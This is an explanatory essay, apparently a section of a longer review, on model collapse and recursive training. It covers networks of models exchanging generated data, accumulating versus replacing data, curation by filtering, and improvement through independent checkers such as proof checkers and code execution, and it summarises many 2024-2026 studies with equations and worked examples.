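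The simplest case agrees with the result for a single model. When coin models are all fit to the same real coin, *s* equals *c*, so β equals the generated share. The network is therefore stable at any generated share below 100%. If a tenth of the data is real, each round reduces a small error to at most nine tenths of its previous size.

The connections between models affect the spectral radius only if the models have different values of β. If every model has the same β, the spectral radius is also β, because each model's weights add up to 1. Suppose model A has a β of 1.5 and model B has a β of 0.5. If each trains on its own outputs, an error in A can grow by half every round. If each trains on the other's outputs, the error halves on its way from A to B and can grow by half on its way back, so at most 75% of it remains after two rounds. In this example, B is firmly anchored in real data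 and stabilises A, which might be unstable alone.

Wei and colleagues extend this reasoning to every feedback cycle in a network. ρ(**D**) is below 1 only if the factors around each cycle multiply to less than 1, so one strong cycle can make the whole network fail the condition. A teacher that never trains on its student's text forms no such cycle with the student.

The stability result assumes that a resting point exists and that the models start near it, and it ignores sampling noise. Its condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that breaks it will not necessarily collapse. Most importantly, it also assumes that the weight on real data stays constant, whereas Theorem 8 describes models that learn from their pool.

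### How exchange makes models alike

A stable network can still settle on the wrong answer, or on too uniform a one. At the resting point, if the models fit their training data well, each model's average output is a weighted average of its own real data and the outputs it reads:

$$f_i = \frac{f_i^{\mathrm{real}} + \lambda_i\sum_j w_{ij}f_j}{1+\lambda_i}$$

Suppose sentences average 10 words in one model's real data and 20 words in another's. Each model trains on half real and half generated text, with the generated text drawn equally from both models. Their average sentence lengths settle at 12.5 and 17.5 words, so the gap falls from 10 words to 5. If 90% of their training text is generated, the averages settle at 14.5 and 15.5. If they again use half real text but take only a tenth of their generated text from each other, the gap settles at 8.3 words.

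This smoothing can help or harm, depending on why the data differed. If both datasets were poor samples of the same kind of writing, with a true average of 15 words, each model would become more accurate. If one contained children's stories and the other contracts, each model would become less accurate for its own kind of writing.

For networks in which models influence each other equally and have the same λ, Wei and colleagues prove that

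$$\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{out}} \le \frac{\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{data}}}{(1+\lambda\mu_2)^2}$$

The two 𝒟's are the variance between the models' average outputs and the variance between the averages of their real datasets. Neither measures the variety within a single model. μ₂ is small when the network contains groups that rarely exchange data, so differences between such groups can persist to higher values of λ. In the first example about sentence length, μ₂ is 1 and the variance falls to a quarter.

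One-sided influence can instead make the models differ more. For example, nine models might have real data that averages 10 words a sentence, and a tenth might have data that averages 20. If four of the nine learn almost entirely from the tenth, half of the models will end up near 20, and the variance of the models' averages will rise from 9 to almost 25. The paper's bound for general networks allows such a rise, because it is never lower than twice the variance in the real data. But if every model fits its training data exactly, exchange in this setup cannot move any model's average outside the range of the real datasets' averages.

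Wei and colleagues tested the theory on four image generators and CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes. In each round, every model generated 10,000 images and trained on 10,000, some real and some generated. In all four networks they compared, image quality fell as the share of generated images rose. Shorter feedback cycles were associated with less damage in this experiment but more in tests on simple artificial data, which suggests that cycle length alone does not determine stability.

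In a second experiment, one model had real images from all ten classes, while each of the others had images from only two or three, such as cats and deer. More generated data and denser connections generally made the models' outputs more alike. Isolated models didn't follow this pattern, but much of their apparent diversity came from instability, so a rise in diversity can mean that models are producing different kinds of bad images.

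### What one model can learn from another

Exchange also has a benefit that a theory of similarity alone leaves out. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, studied models that have some public real data in common and some private real data of their own. In each round the models add outputs to a shared pool, and each trains on a mixture of the pool and its original data. For linear regression, in which a model estimates numerical weights from noisy examples, the process obeys two equations:

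$$M_t = R + G\,M_{t-1}, \qquad C_t = G\,(E + C_{t-1})\,G^{\top}$$

*M* measures how much each model's expected estimate depends on each real dataset, and *C* is the random error that the generated data adds. The matrix *R* represents what the models learn directly from real data, *G* represents what they learn from the pool, and *E* is the noise in the pool. If the spectral radius of *G* is below 1, the influence of the starting models fades and the random error levels off. If the models train only on generated data, *R* is zero and the error variance grows steadily, as it does in the random walk of a single model.

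A small example shows how knowledge can spread. Apples cost 2 and pears cost 3, but model A has real data only on apples and model B only on pears. Each starts with an estimate of 0 for the price it has never seen. They give equal weight to their own real data and to a pool in which both models quote both prices. Ignoring noise, their estimates for pears develop as follows:

| Round | Model A | Model B |
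|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 2.44 |
| 10 | 2.89 | 2.94 |

Both estimates approach 3, so model A learns a price for which it has no real data, although model B's estimate gets worse before it recovers. Without real data, both models would settle on 1.5 after one round and stay there, which is the wrong consensus of Theorem 8. But if each model quoted only the price for which it had real data, A would learn the right price for pears in one round and B's estimate would stay right throughout. A committee can therefore avoid much of the damage if each member writes only about subjects on which it has real data.

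Vu and colleagues used this division of labour in their language-model experiments. They trained one model on science questions and another on grade-school mathematics, with extracts from books as the public data. In each round, each model completed prompts from its own dataset, and both models trained on the results. The largest models tested were two copies of Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The table gives their cross-entropy on test answers (lower is better) before and after eight rounds. In all three conditions, half of any real data was private.

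| Model and task | Before | After, no generated data | After, half generated | After, all generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Science model on mathematics | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Mathematics model on science | 3.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

When half the training data was generated, each model improved greatly on the other's task and lost almost nothing on its own. When all of it was generated, the models still learned from each other but got worse at their own tasks. Vu and colleagues found the same pattern in two pairs of smaller models.

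The experiment shows that one model can learn something new from another, but not that the pair discovered anything. When half the training data was generated, no model in these pairs outperformed the specialist in the specialist's own field. The prompts were real questions from the private datasets, so if they remained in the training text, part of the improvement came from human writing. A lower cross-entropy may also partly reflect familiarity with the form of the answers, so it does not by itself show that the science model got better at solving math problems.

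The models also became more alike. Vu and colleagues converted the models' outputs into numerical representations of their meaning and compared them on a scale where 1 is the maximum similarity. In a 15-round experiment in which half the data was generated, similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 on science, from 0.88 to 0.93 on mathematics and from 0.50 to 0.64 on the public text. Some of this increase is expected from successful teaching, since two models that know the same answers should give similar ones. That explanation is weaker for the public text, where neither model was a specialist. But similarity on that text rose to 0.59 even when the models exchanged nothing, so the exchange explains only part of the change.

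In the linear theory, Vu and colleagues compare each model with an ideal learner that has direct access to everyone's real data. That learner has the lowest error of any unbiased method, so models that only exchange generated data cannot beat it in the long run. In a simulation with four models, even the best mixture tested fell short of it.

A broader limit follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that Zenil and colleagues discuss for a single learner. Processing data cannot add information about anything outside the data. A closed committee's outputs depend only on chance and the information its members started with, so they cannot contain more information about the world than the members had between them. The outputs may still make that information more useful. If one model has learned that Paris is north of Lyon and another that Lyon is north of Marseille, a successor that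 learns both facts may infer that Paris is north of Marseille, even if neither earlier model could. A committee is therefore limited to what its members can infer from their combined information, which may be much more than any one of them could infer alone.

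## The case that keeping and curating data prevents collapse

In most demonstrations of collapse, the trainer throws away the real data after the first round. Many researchers think that this step causes most of the damage, and that self-training is fairly safe if the trainer keeps old data and selects new data carefully. Their main evidence is a calculation that compares discarding old data with keeping it.

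### Why accumulation bounds the error

Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed linear regression, in which a model predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. The first model learns its weights from noisy real examples. It then labels the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same size, and the next model learns from those labels. Under replacement, each new set of weights equals the last set plus an error from the new noise. These errors accumulate as in the earlier random walk, so after *n* rounds the expected squared error is *n* times that of the first model.

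Under accumulation, the trainer has *n* equal blocks of data in round *n*. The last model already fits the older *n* − 1 blocks as well as possible, so those blocks alone would give its weights again. The new block alone would give the last model's weights plus an error. Fitting all the blocks together averages these results:

$$\hat w_n = \frac{(n-1)\,\hat w_{n-1} + (\hat w_{n-1}+e_n)}{n} = \hat w_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n}$$

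Each round's error now enters at 1/*n* of its size, so it adds only 1/*n*² as much to the squared error. The complete result is

$$E_n = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{n^2}\right) \le \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise and *d* is the number of weights. However many rounds follow, the squared error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first model.

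A trainer who accumulates data also has more of it each round, which might explain the benefit. To separate the effect of keeping old data from the effect of having more data, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a trainer who discards all earlier data but generates *n* blocks in round *n*. The table gives the squared error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Round | Replacement | Replacement with growing samples | Accumulation |
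|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Larger samples greatly slow the growth of error, but here only accumulation stops it. The error would also stay bounded without accumulation if the generated samples grew slightly faster. But *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) gives an example in which every fit also errs slightly in the same direction, and there the samples must grow faster than the square of the round number to keep the error bounded.

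The share of real data under accumulation is 1/*n*, which goes to zero, so this is another case in which a vanishing share does not lead to collapse. The fresh real data in Zenil's equations pulls the model back toward the truth, whereas old data here only makes each further step away from the truth smaller.

The calculation assumes that the real relationship is linear, so the model can represent it. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, extended the result to a much wider class of models fitted by maximum likelihood, the method that chooses the parameters under which the data is most probable. Under standard statistical assumptions, accumulation prevents collapse even as the real share of the data approaches zero. They also proved that some such assumptions are necessary. Without them, a model can collapse arbitrarily quickly even if the original data stays in the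 training set.

### Tests on neural networks

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. In each round they trained a new model from scratch and had it write as much text as the original collection contained. Cross-entropy on test stories rose at every model size when the new text replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when it was added to that data. Extra training may explain part of the fall, because a larger dataset meant more updates. But when they made the dataset equally large using only generated text, the models still got worse, though more slowly than under replacement, as in the regression.

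OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the original TinyStories dataset, so the "real" data in this experiment was also synthetic. But it came from outside the loop and stayed fixed, and that was enough to prevent the decline.

The results for other kinds of data are less consistent. A model that generates the shapes of molecules kept a roughly constant error over eight rounds of accumulation. A model that generates faces got worse, though much more slowly than under replacement. Its later faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear, so accumulation can limit average error while still losing rare features. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which a different image model deteriorated quickly despite accumulation, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

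### What counts as collapse

Whether the slow decline of the face model counts as collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and sorted their eight definitions into three families, which concern error on real data, distortion of the model's distribution, and a weaker benefit from additional data. Some papers give no explicit definition, and some use several without saying so.

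In the regression table, accumulation raises the squared error from 1 to 1.64, which counts as collapse if any increase does, but not if the error must grow without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues found a real dispute of this kind over a face generator whose error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same figure as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) still describes the field as lacking a general definition.

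The best-known result against the optimists uses a definition of the third kind. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proved for a regression problem that larger training sets can stop improving a model even when only 1% of the data is generated. It also found that larger models can make the problem worse, although very large ones may reduce but not eliminate it.

A simple average shows how so little synthetic data can matter. Suppose that real measurements average 10, with a standard deviation of 1, and that 1% of the dataset comes from a model whose outputs average 11. As the dataset grows, its average approaches 10.01. With 100 measurements, this bias of 0.01 is negligible compared with the typical sampling error of 0.1. With 10,000 measurements the two are equal, and with a million nearly all of the remaining error is bias, which more data from the same mixture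 can't remove.

This result is consistent with the one on accumulation. Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether a model keeps getting better as its dataset grows, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether successive models keep getting worse. A model could already be very good when it stops improving, so how much strong collapse matters in practice depends on how large the bias in the generated data is.

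Evidence from larger language models suggests that the size of the bias depends on the kind of text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that one round of training on a mixture of natural and rephrased text did not degrade performance at foreseeable scales. Generated text in the style of a textbook often degraded it, even when most of the mixture was natural. This is probably because a model has to supply more of the content itself when it writes a textbook than when it rephrases a document. The finding covers a single round, so it is only weak evidence about whether errors build up over many rounds.

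Researchers also disagree on how much generated data is safe. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes an upper limit that varies with the task. *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) lists results that range from a fixed threshold to a requirement that the share of generated data approach zero. It also cites a proof by He and colleagues that, for estimating means and covariances, the best weight on real data is the reciprocal of the golden ratio, or about 62%.

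The best weight for new measurements is below 100% only because the trainer discards the old ones, and the last model's outputs retain some information about them. If the trainer receives 100 new measurements in each round, giving 100 of those outputs a weight of 38% eventually makes the variance of the estimate 38% lower than using the new measurements alone. Keeping the old measurements would work much better, since ten rounds of them would lower the variance by 90%.

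### One outside data point per round

News reports in 2026 suggested that almost no real data is needed. They concerned a theoretical paper in *Physical Review Letters* by four physicists and statisticians. In its preprint, Jangjoo, Di Sarra and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, studied exponential families, in which the probability of an outcome *s* depends on a list of features φ and an adjustable parameter θ for each:

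$$p(s\,|\,\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\exp\Big(\sum_a \theta_a\,\phi_a(s)\Big)$$

*Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Coin flips, bell curves and the standard physical model of a magnet belong to this class. Fitting these models by maximum likelihood gives each feature the same average under the model as in the data.

With generated data alone, these averages drift to an extreme, such as all heads for a coin, as they did in Zenil's equations. Jangjoo and colleagues then added *m* fresh points from the true distribution *q* to the *M* generated points in each round. When *M* is large, their equations give the following long-run distribution of the parameters:

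$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\big(-2m\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)\big)$$

*M* does not appear in this formula, so a single outside point per round has the same long-run effect among a thousand generated points as among a million, although the model takes longer to settle among a million. Surprisingly, this holds however small the share of real data is.

The same formula shows that one outside point per round helps little. For a bell curve with a known standard deviation of 1 and an unknown centre, the model's centre typically ends up about 0.7 away from the true one. That is hardly better than estimating the centre from a single measurement, which has a typical error of 1. With 100 outside points per round, the typical error is 0.07. A trainer who ignored the generated data and simply kept the one outside point from each round would have a typical error of 0.1 after 100 rounds, and the error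 would keep shrinking.

Jangjoo and colleagues use "preventing collapse" to mean keeping the model away from the extreme states in which variety disappears. They found that a trainer can also do this without outside data by adding a prior, which is a preference for some parameter values over others. According to their equations, the long-run distribution of the parameters then depends only on the prior, so the model keeps its variety but loses everything it learned from the original data.

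King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) reported that one data point prevents collapse "in all cases", but this is true, at most, only of the models in the paper. The team saw similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and hopes to test larger networks. The derivation may not carry over to larger networks, because it requires every small change in the parameters to alter the distribution, and in large neural networks many changes leave it the same.

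### Changing how the model trains

Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) changed the loss function rather than the data. In *ForTIFAI*, later published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, they observed that a fine-tuned model is more confident about its own text than about unseen text. Training on that text makes it more confident still. They therefore used truncated cross-entropy, which ignores tokens the model already gives a probability above a threshold, usually 0.9. If the model gives "Pond" a probability of 0.95 after "Walden", that token has no effect on training.

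The team tested this on versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3 with about a billion parameters each. In each of six stages, the latest model regenerated all the earlier text, and the team added a fixed-size block of new human text. The share of human text fell from 100% to about a sixth. This set-up is more realistic than pure replacement, but it still discards the original of every earlier text.

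The abstract's figure of over 2.3 times compares how long models lasted before failing with truncated and with ordinary cross-entropy. The abstract describes it as tolerance for over 2.3 times more synthetic data, and Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, repeated it as a 2.3 times higher proportion of synthetic data. The team tested whether Llama preferred true to false continuations of passages from the first block, which the models regenerated at every stage, and counted a score below 75% as failure. The score fell below 75% between the first and second generation with ordinary cross-entropy, and after three generations with truncated cross-entropy. The preprint's conclusion gives the improvement as 1.7 times.

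The benchmark scores are less impressive, because truncated cross-entropy started ahead of the ordinary version but did not slow the average decline. When Llama trained on Wikipedia text, its average score over three tests was 65.9% with ordinary cross-entropy and 67.8% with the truncated version before any generated text entered the training. After five further stages, the scores were 59.4% and 61.1%, a drop of between six and seven points for each. The truncated version's lead did grow on the test of factual recall, from 0.8 to 2.2 points.

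In *ForTIFAI*'s simulation of a bell curve, a threshold of 0.85 delayed the loss of variety, but one of 0.80 could make the variance grow without limit. The loss function counteracts narrowing but has no information about the true distribution's width, so someone has to choose the right amount of correction.

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, provide better evidence that ordinary training choices cause such narrowing. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, answer 3,000 trivia questions and trained it on its own answers, repeating this for five rounds with no real data. Its accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions hardly changed, falling from 57.3% to 56.7%. But it became overconfident, and the accuracy of its most confident fifth of answers fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

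Sumit and colleagues traced the growing confidence to two common practices. They trained the model twice on each answer, which pulled it toward that answer, and their sampling method cut off improbable tokens. Together, these practices reduced the entropy of the model's answers by 60% over four rounds. When the team trained once on each answer and sampled from the full distribution, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 nats in the first round and 0.296 four rounds later. They ran this version only once, but the result matches what the mathematics of self-imitation predicts. Truncated cross-entropy also removed most of the overconfidence and left accuracy at 56.8%.

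### Curation as reweighting

Curators delete duplicates, drop garbled pages and take more text from sources they trust. Each of these choices reweights the data, like the earlier filter that raised a model's accuracy from 60% to 82%. In general, if a filter keeps good texts at a rate *a* and bad texts at a rate *b*, the odds that a text is good change as follows:

$$\frac{\text{good}'}{\text{bad}'} = \frac{\text{good}}{\text{bad}}\times\frac{a}{b}$$

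The gain therefore depends only on how well the filter tells good texts from bad ones. Suppose that 60% of the paragraphs a model writes are sound, 30% are fluent but false, and 10% are garbled. A filter that removes only garbled text raises the sound share to 67%. The successor, trained on the remaining text, writes no garbled paragraphs, so the same filter removes nothing from its output. A third of the paragraphs will remain false until someone adds a filter that checks whether they are true, for example by comparing them with an encyclopedia. No filter can add a kind of paragraph that the model never writes, because filtering only changes the proportions of the kinds it does write.

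Many curators filter text by perplexity, on the theory that it separates good text from bad. If the model that wrote the text also computes the perplexity, the filter relies only on the model's own distribution and adds no outside signal. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested such a filter on the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open family of language models. These are much larger than the models in most studies of collapse. In each of three rounds, a model wrote a billion tokens, either without a prompt or by continuing short pieces of its original training text, and then trained on them.

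The models got slightly worse. Over six standard tests, the smaller model's average fell from 59.9% to between 58.4% and 59.0%, depending on how it generated the text, and the larger model's fell from 65.3% to between 63.1% and 63.6%. The team also had the smaller model generate three times as much text as it needed and kept only the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. After one round, the model scored 59.8% with the lowest third, 59.9% with the middle third and 59.5% with the highest, compared with 59.5% without a filter. Keeping the middle third avoided the small loss, but no filter raised the average above the original 59.9%.

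As a control, the team trained the same models on a billion tokens of real text from a later stage of OLMo-2's original training. The smaller model improved to 60.6% and the larger one stayed at 65.3%, so the training settings alone don't explain the decline. The diversity of the generated text had no consistent relation to the scores, and its quality appeared to matter more. GPT-4o rated the original training text above what the smaller model wrote from scratch in 86% of comparisons after one round and 98% after three.

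Nakamura and colleagues conclude that collapse is inherent in naive self-training, and that reported successes come from pipelines in which human designers "inject external intelligence". Their results fit this explanation of the successes, but they did not test such a pipeline. They also did not test accumulation, since their models saw no original text during the three rounds except the short prompts. And the flat entropy that Sumit and colleagues measured suggests that at least some of the damage comes from avoidable details of training.

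Gezici and Giannotti (2026), in *Learning by Surprise*, report a much better result with perplexity. When they favoured the most surprising documents in fine-tuning, the models sometimes did as well as models trained on human data, or better. Their method doesn't require labels for human and generated text. The two studies may be compatible, because the most surprising documents in a mixed collection may tend to be the human ones. Favouring them would then bring in more outside information, which the filter can't do if the model wrote the whole collection.

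### Generated text on the web

Training text collected from the web is a mixed collection of this kind. Sun and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI wrote up to 40% of the content on some popular sites, such as Quora, though that figure doesn't apply to the web as a whole. The damage depends on both the share of generated text and how people curate it. They edit some of it, choose which answers to post and often discard the rest.

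Web data accumulates more than it is replaced, because old pages mostly stay available and developers keep copies of earlier collections. Training sets have also grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3. Gerstgrasser and colleagues regard their set-up as pessimistic because it adds everything the models write to the training data without selection.

Whether a model collapses also depends on the source of the generated text. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) treats models as a network and shows that a model collapses only if data from an unstable source reaches it, directly or through other models. A model trained only on generated text can remain stable if the model that wrote the text is stable. A developer who can identify text from stable models therefore does not need to remove all generated text.

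A growing collection can still make models more alike. Wang and colleagues gave three models, from companies in the United States, China and France, a shared collection of 20 human posts about cryptocurrencies. At each step, every model read a random half of the collection and added one sentence on the future of Bitcoin. After 60 steps, the collection held 180 generated sentences and the original 20 posts. One measure of the distance between the models' answers had fallen from over 20 to about 5, and all three models were writing almost the same sentence about mainstream adoption and market volatility.

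The models read the collection but did not train on it, so this was not model collapse in the usual sense. All three also answered a single question from the same small set of texts, which would encourage agreement anyway. The experiment still shows that keeping all the human texts is not enough to preserve a variety of views if generated texts increasingly outnumber them.

### Preventing decline and producing improvement

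Even with perfect accumulation, the squared error in the regression table rises from 1 toward 1.64, so the first model is the best in the sequence. A developer who wanted only to avoid the decline could stop after training that model. In the example with 100 new measurements per round, the estimate can become more accurate than one batch would allow, but only because new measurements keep arriving.

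Sumit and colleagues also tested the standard defence against collapse by replacing half of Qwen's answers to the trivia questions with the correct reference answers in each round. After five rounds the model scored 56.9% on the separate multiple-choice questions, compared with 56.7% without the reference answers and 57.3% before any training. It had also become underconfident by 19 percentage points. Training on half correct answers therefore preserved the abilities that the multiple-choice questions tested but did not measurably improve them. Those questions covered different material from the trivia, so the model may have learned trivia that they did not test.

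## The case that independent checking turns generation into improvement

Keeping old data can stop a model from getting worse, but it provides no way to identify which of the model's new answers are right. Another group of researchers argues that training on model-generated outputs improves a model when a check outside its control determines which outputs to keep.

Suppose a model answers 40% of a set of questions correctly, and a checker passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker passes 38 right ones and 6 wrong ones, so about 86% of the answers it passes are right. A successor that learns to reproduce those answers will be right about 86% of the time, even though the first model wrote every answer it learned from. However, the trainer has to generate more than twice as much text as the successor uses.

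The result of the next round depends on which wrong answers the checker accepted. If it misses a random tenth of all errors, the odds of a right answer grow 9.5-fold every round. If it instead always accepts answers in the wrong units, which make up 6 of the original 60 errors, and always rejects all other errors, the first round gives the same 86%, but all the remaining errors are unit errors. The second round then removes none of them and still rejects 5% of the right answers.

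| Rounds of filtering | Accuracy if the checker misses errors at random | Accuracy if it always passes one kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| 2 | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 85.1% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 80.0% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 33.9% |

When the checker sometimes rejects right answers, answers in the wrong units grow from 6% of the model's output to 14% after one round and to two thirds after fifty. If it never rejected a right answer, accuracy would stay at 87%, but the unit errors would remain. The two cases are almost the same after the first round, so one successful round of filtering is poor evidence that the next will succeed.

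### Right answers that a model cannot pick out

Filtering works only if the model produces some good answers. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) with a transformer, the type of neural network that underlies language models. They trained it on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. When the model gave one answer per matrix, that answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it gave 50, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices, but the one it assigned the highest probability was that accurate for only 19.2%.

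The team then trained new transformers on the first one's answers. Without a checker, a new transformer did worse than the original even with 10 million examples, fifty times as many as the original was trained on. When a program discarded every answer that was off by more than 1%, accuracy nearly doubled. The team also tried noisier checkers, which let some wrong answers through at random. With 10 million examples, the new transformer still beat the original until the checker let through roughly half of the wrong answers.

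Feng and colleagues explain this tolerance with a theorem about a simpler task, in which a classifier learns to assign one of two labels. Let φ be the share of right labels that the checker keeps and ψ the share of wrong ones. With unlimited data, the new classifier is perfect if the generator's error rate is below

$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

and always wrong if the error rate is above it. At this threshold, right and wrong labels are equally common among those that the checker keeps. Without a checker the threshold is one half. For a checker that passes 95% of right labels and 10% of wrong ones it is about 0.90, so even a generator that is wrong in 85% of cases could train a perfect successor.

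The result is so favourable partly because the theorem assumes simple errors. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that it treats errors as random noise on the labels, whereas a real generator's errors have structure. Random errors average out in a large dataset, but a repeated error, such as always answering in the wrong units, would not.

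In their second experiment, Feng and colleagues had Llama-2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, summarise news articles, and then trained it on the one-eighth of the summaries that a checker rated highest. When the checker measured word overlap with journalists' summaries, the new model outperformed one trained on all the human summaries. When the checker was Llama-3, which wrote better summaries than Llama-2, the selection worked no better than choosing at random. Being good at a task evidently does not make a model good at checking another model's attempts.

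### Settling at the checker's own knowledge

Yi and colleagues asked what happens over many rounds if the checker is slightly wrong. Their mathematics concerns linear regression, but estimating a single length shows the same effect. Imagine a table that is 10 feet long and a model whose estimates average 9 feet, with a standard deviation of 1. The checker accepts any estimate within a foot of 10.5. Each successor learns the average of the accepted estimates and keeps the same spread. With unlimited samples, the average estimate changes as follows:

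| Round | Average estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 10.39 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 10.47 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 10.49 | 0.49 |

The first round removes almost nine tenths of the error, but the later rounds add almost half of it back. The model settles at 10.5, the middle of the checker's range.

In the regression problem, the checker accepts data that fit a range of plausible weights centred on θ*c*. Yi and colleagues prove that the model's weights θ*k* after *k* rounds satisfy

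$$\mathbb{E}\|\theta_k-\theta_c\|^2 \le \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\|\theta_0-\theta_c\|^2 + \text{noise}$$

where ρ is less than 1 and the noise vanishes if the number of accepted samples grows without limit. The model therefore converges on the centre of the checker's range, wherever it started. A stricter checker gets it there sooner but doesn't change where it ends up. If the centre is the truth, the model keeps improving. If the centre is slightly off, the model improves for a while and then levels off or gets worse, and if it is far off, the model ends up worse than it began. Without a checker there is no such pull, since perfect self-imitation leaves a model where it is.

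Tests on neural networks followed the predicted pattern. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits and a checker on up to 60,000. In each of 40 rounds, they kept the 10% of generated images that the checker rated most realistic. On a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better, the best generator scored 21.2, compared with 17.6 for one trained directly on the 60,000 images. Without a checker, the images deteriorated badly, and with weak checkers they stopped improving early or got worse. The team also had a small language model summarise news for 15 rounds and kept the summaries closest to human ones. The model improved at first and then levelled off.

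In these experiments the checker had much more real data than the generator. Its verdicts passed on some of what it had learned from that data, but the image generator still fell short of what it could have learned from the images directly. Training on the verdicts is an efficient way to use a checker's knowledge, but these experiments do not show that a loop of generation and checking can go beyond that knowledge.

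The experiment on 48 hidden rules in the September revision of Zenil's paper is an extreme case. Accuracy was 0.54 when the program was given its own predictions, 0.99 with random true digits and 1.00 with chosen ones. It found the right rule in 42 of the 48 cases with random digits and in all 48 with chosen ones. Zenil and colleagues call the source of these digits a verifier, but it supplied true data rather than judging the program's proposals, which nearly guarantees the result. Identifying one of the benchmark's 11,250 rules takes about 13.5 bits of information. The program started with 8 digits, which supply at most 8 bits, and 14 true digits can add up to 14 more.

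A yes-or-no verdict would have revealed just as much in this experiment, because a digit that isn't 0 must be 1. Rejecting a proof or an essay reveals far less, since countless other texts remain possible. The more informative comparison is between the two conditions with true digits, where the program needed an average of 7.25 cycles to find the rule with random digits and 5.04 with chosen ones. A learner that can direct its questions therefore gets more out of each answer.

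### Checkers that apply rules

A checker that can apply rules doesn't need to have the answers. The classic example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017. It learned Go, chess and shogi from the rules alone, starting with random moves. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search program used these suggestions to look several moves ahead. After each game, training adjusted the network toward the moves the search had favored and toward the actual result. Looking ahead produced better moves than the network's first guesses, and the rules determined who had won, so a move the network overrated tended to lose games. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, 28 times and never lost. The rules of chess were enough to check play better than any human's.

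A proof checker does the same for mathematics. This program tests whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms and the earlier steps, even in a proof that nobody has seen before. Chen and colleagues note that a system that learns to prove theorems against such a checker can go on indefinitely without accepting a false improvement.

Long proofs are hard to write without a checker, even for a very reliable author. If a proof had 10,000 steps and a model got each one right 99.9% of the time, the chance of a flawless proof would be about 1 in 22,000. A checker would catch the steps that failed at the first attempt, about ten of them, and the model could redo them. The checker guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so people still have to confirm that this statement means what they intended.

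The Fermat proof is evidence about checked output rather than retraining, because it is valid whether or not developers train a model on the accepted steps. The agents were also formalising a theorem that people had already proved. For a new result, Chen and colleagues cite FunSearch, in which a language model wrote programs and an automatic evaluator scored them. FunSearch improved the known bounds for the cap set problem, a question about how many points one can choose in a grid with no three on a line.

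### Self-play with running code

AlphaZero always had an opponent of its own strength, so its games were never far too easy or too hard. A language model that learns from exercises similarly needs ones that match its ability. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both set and solve the exercises, and used the programming language Python to get the correct answers.

Each exercise involves a program, an input and the resulting output. In one type, the model sees the program and the input and predicts the output. In another, it sees the program and the output and finds an input that produces that output. In the third, it sees some pairs of inputs and outputs and writes a program, which Python tests on other pairs. Python also runs each proposed program twice and discards it if it crashes or the two outputs differ.

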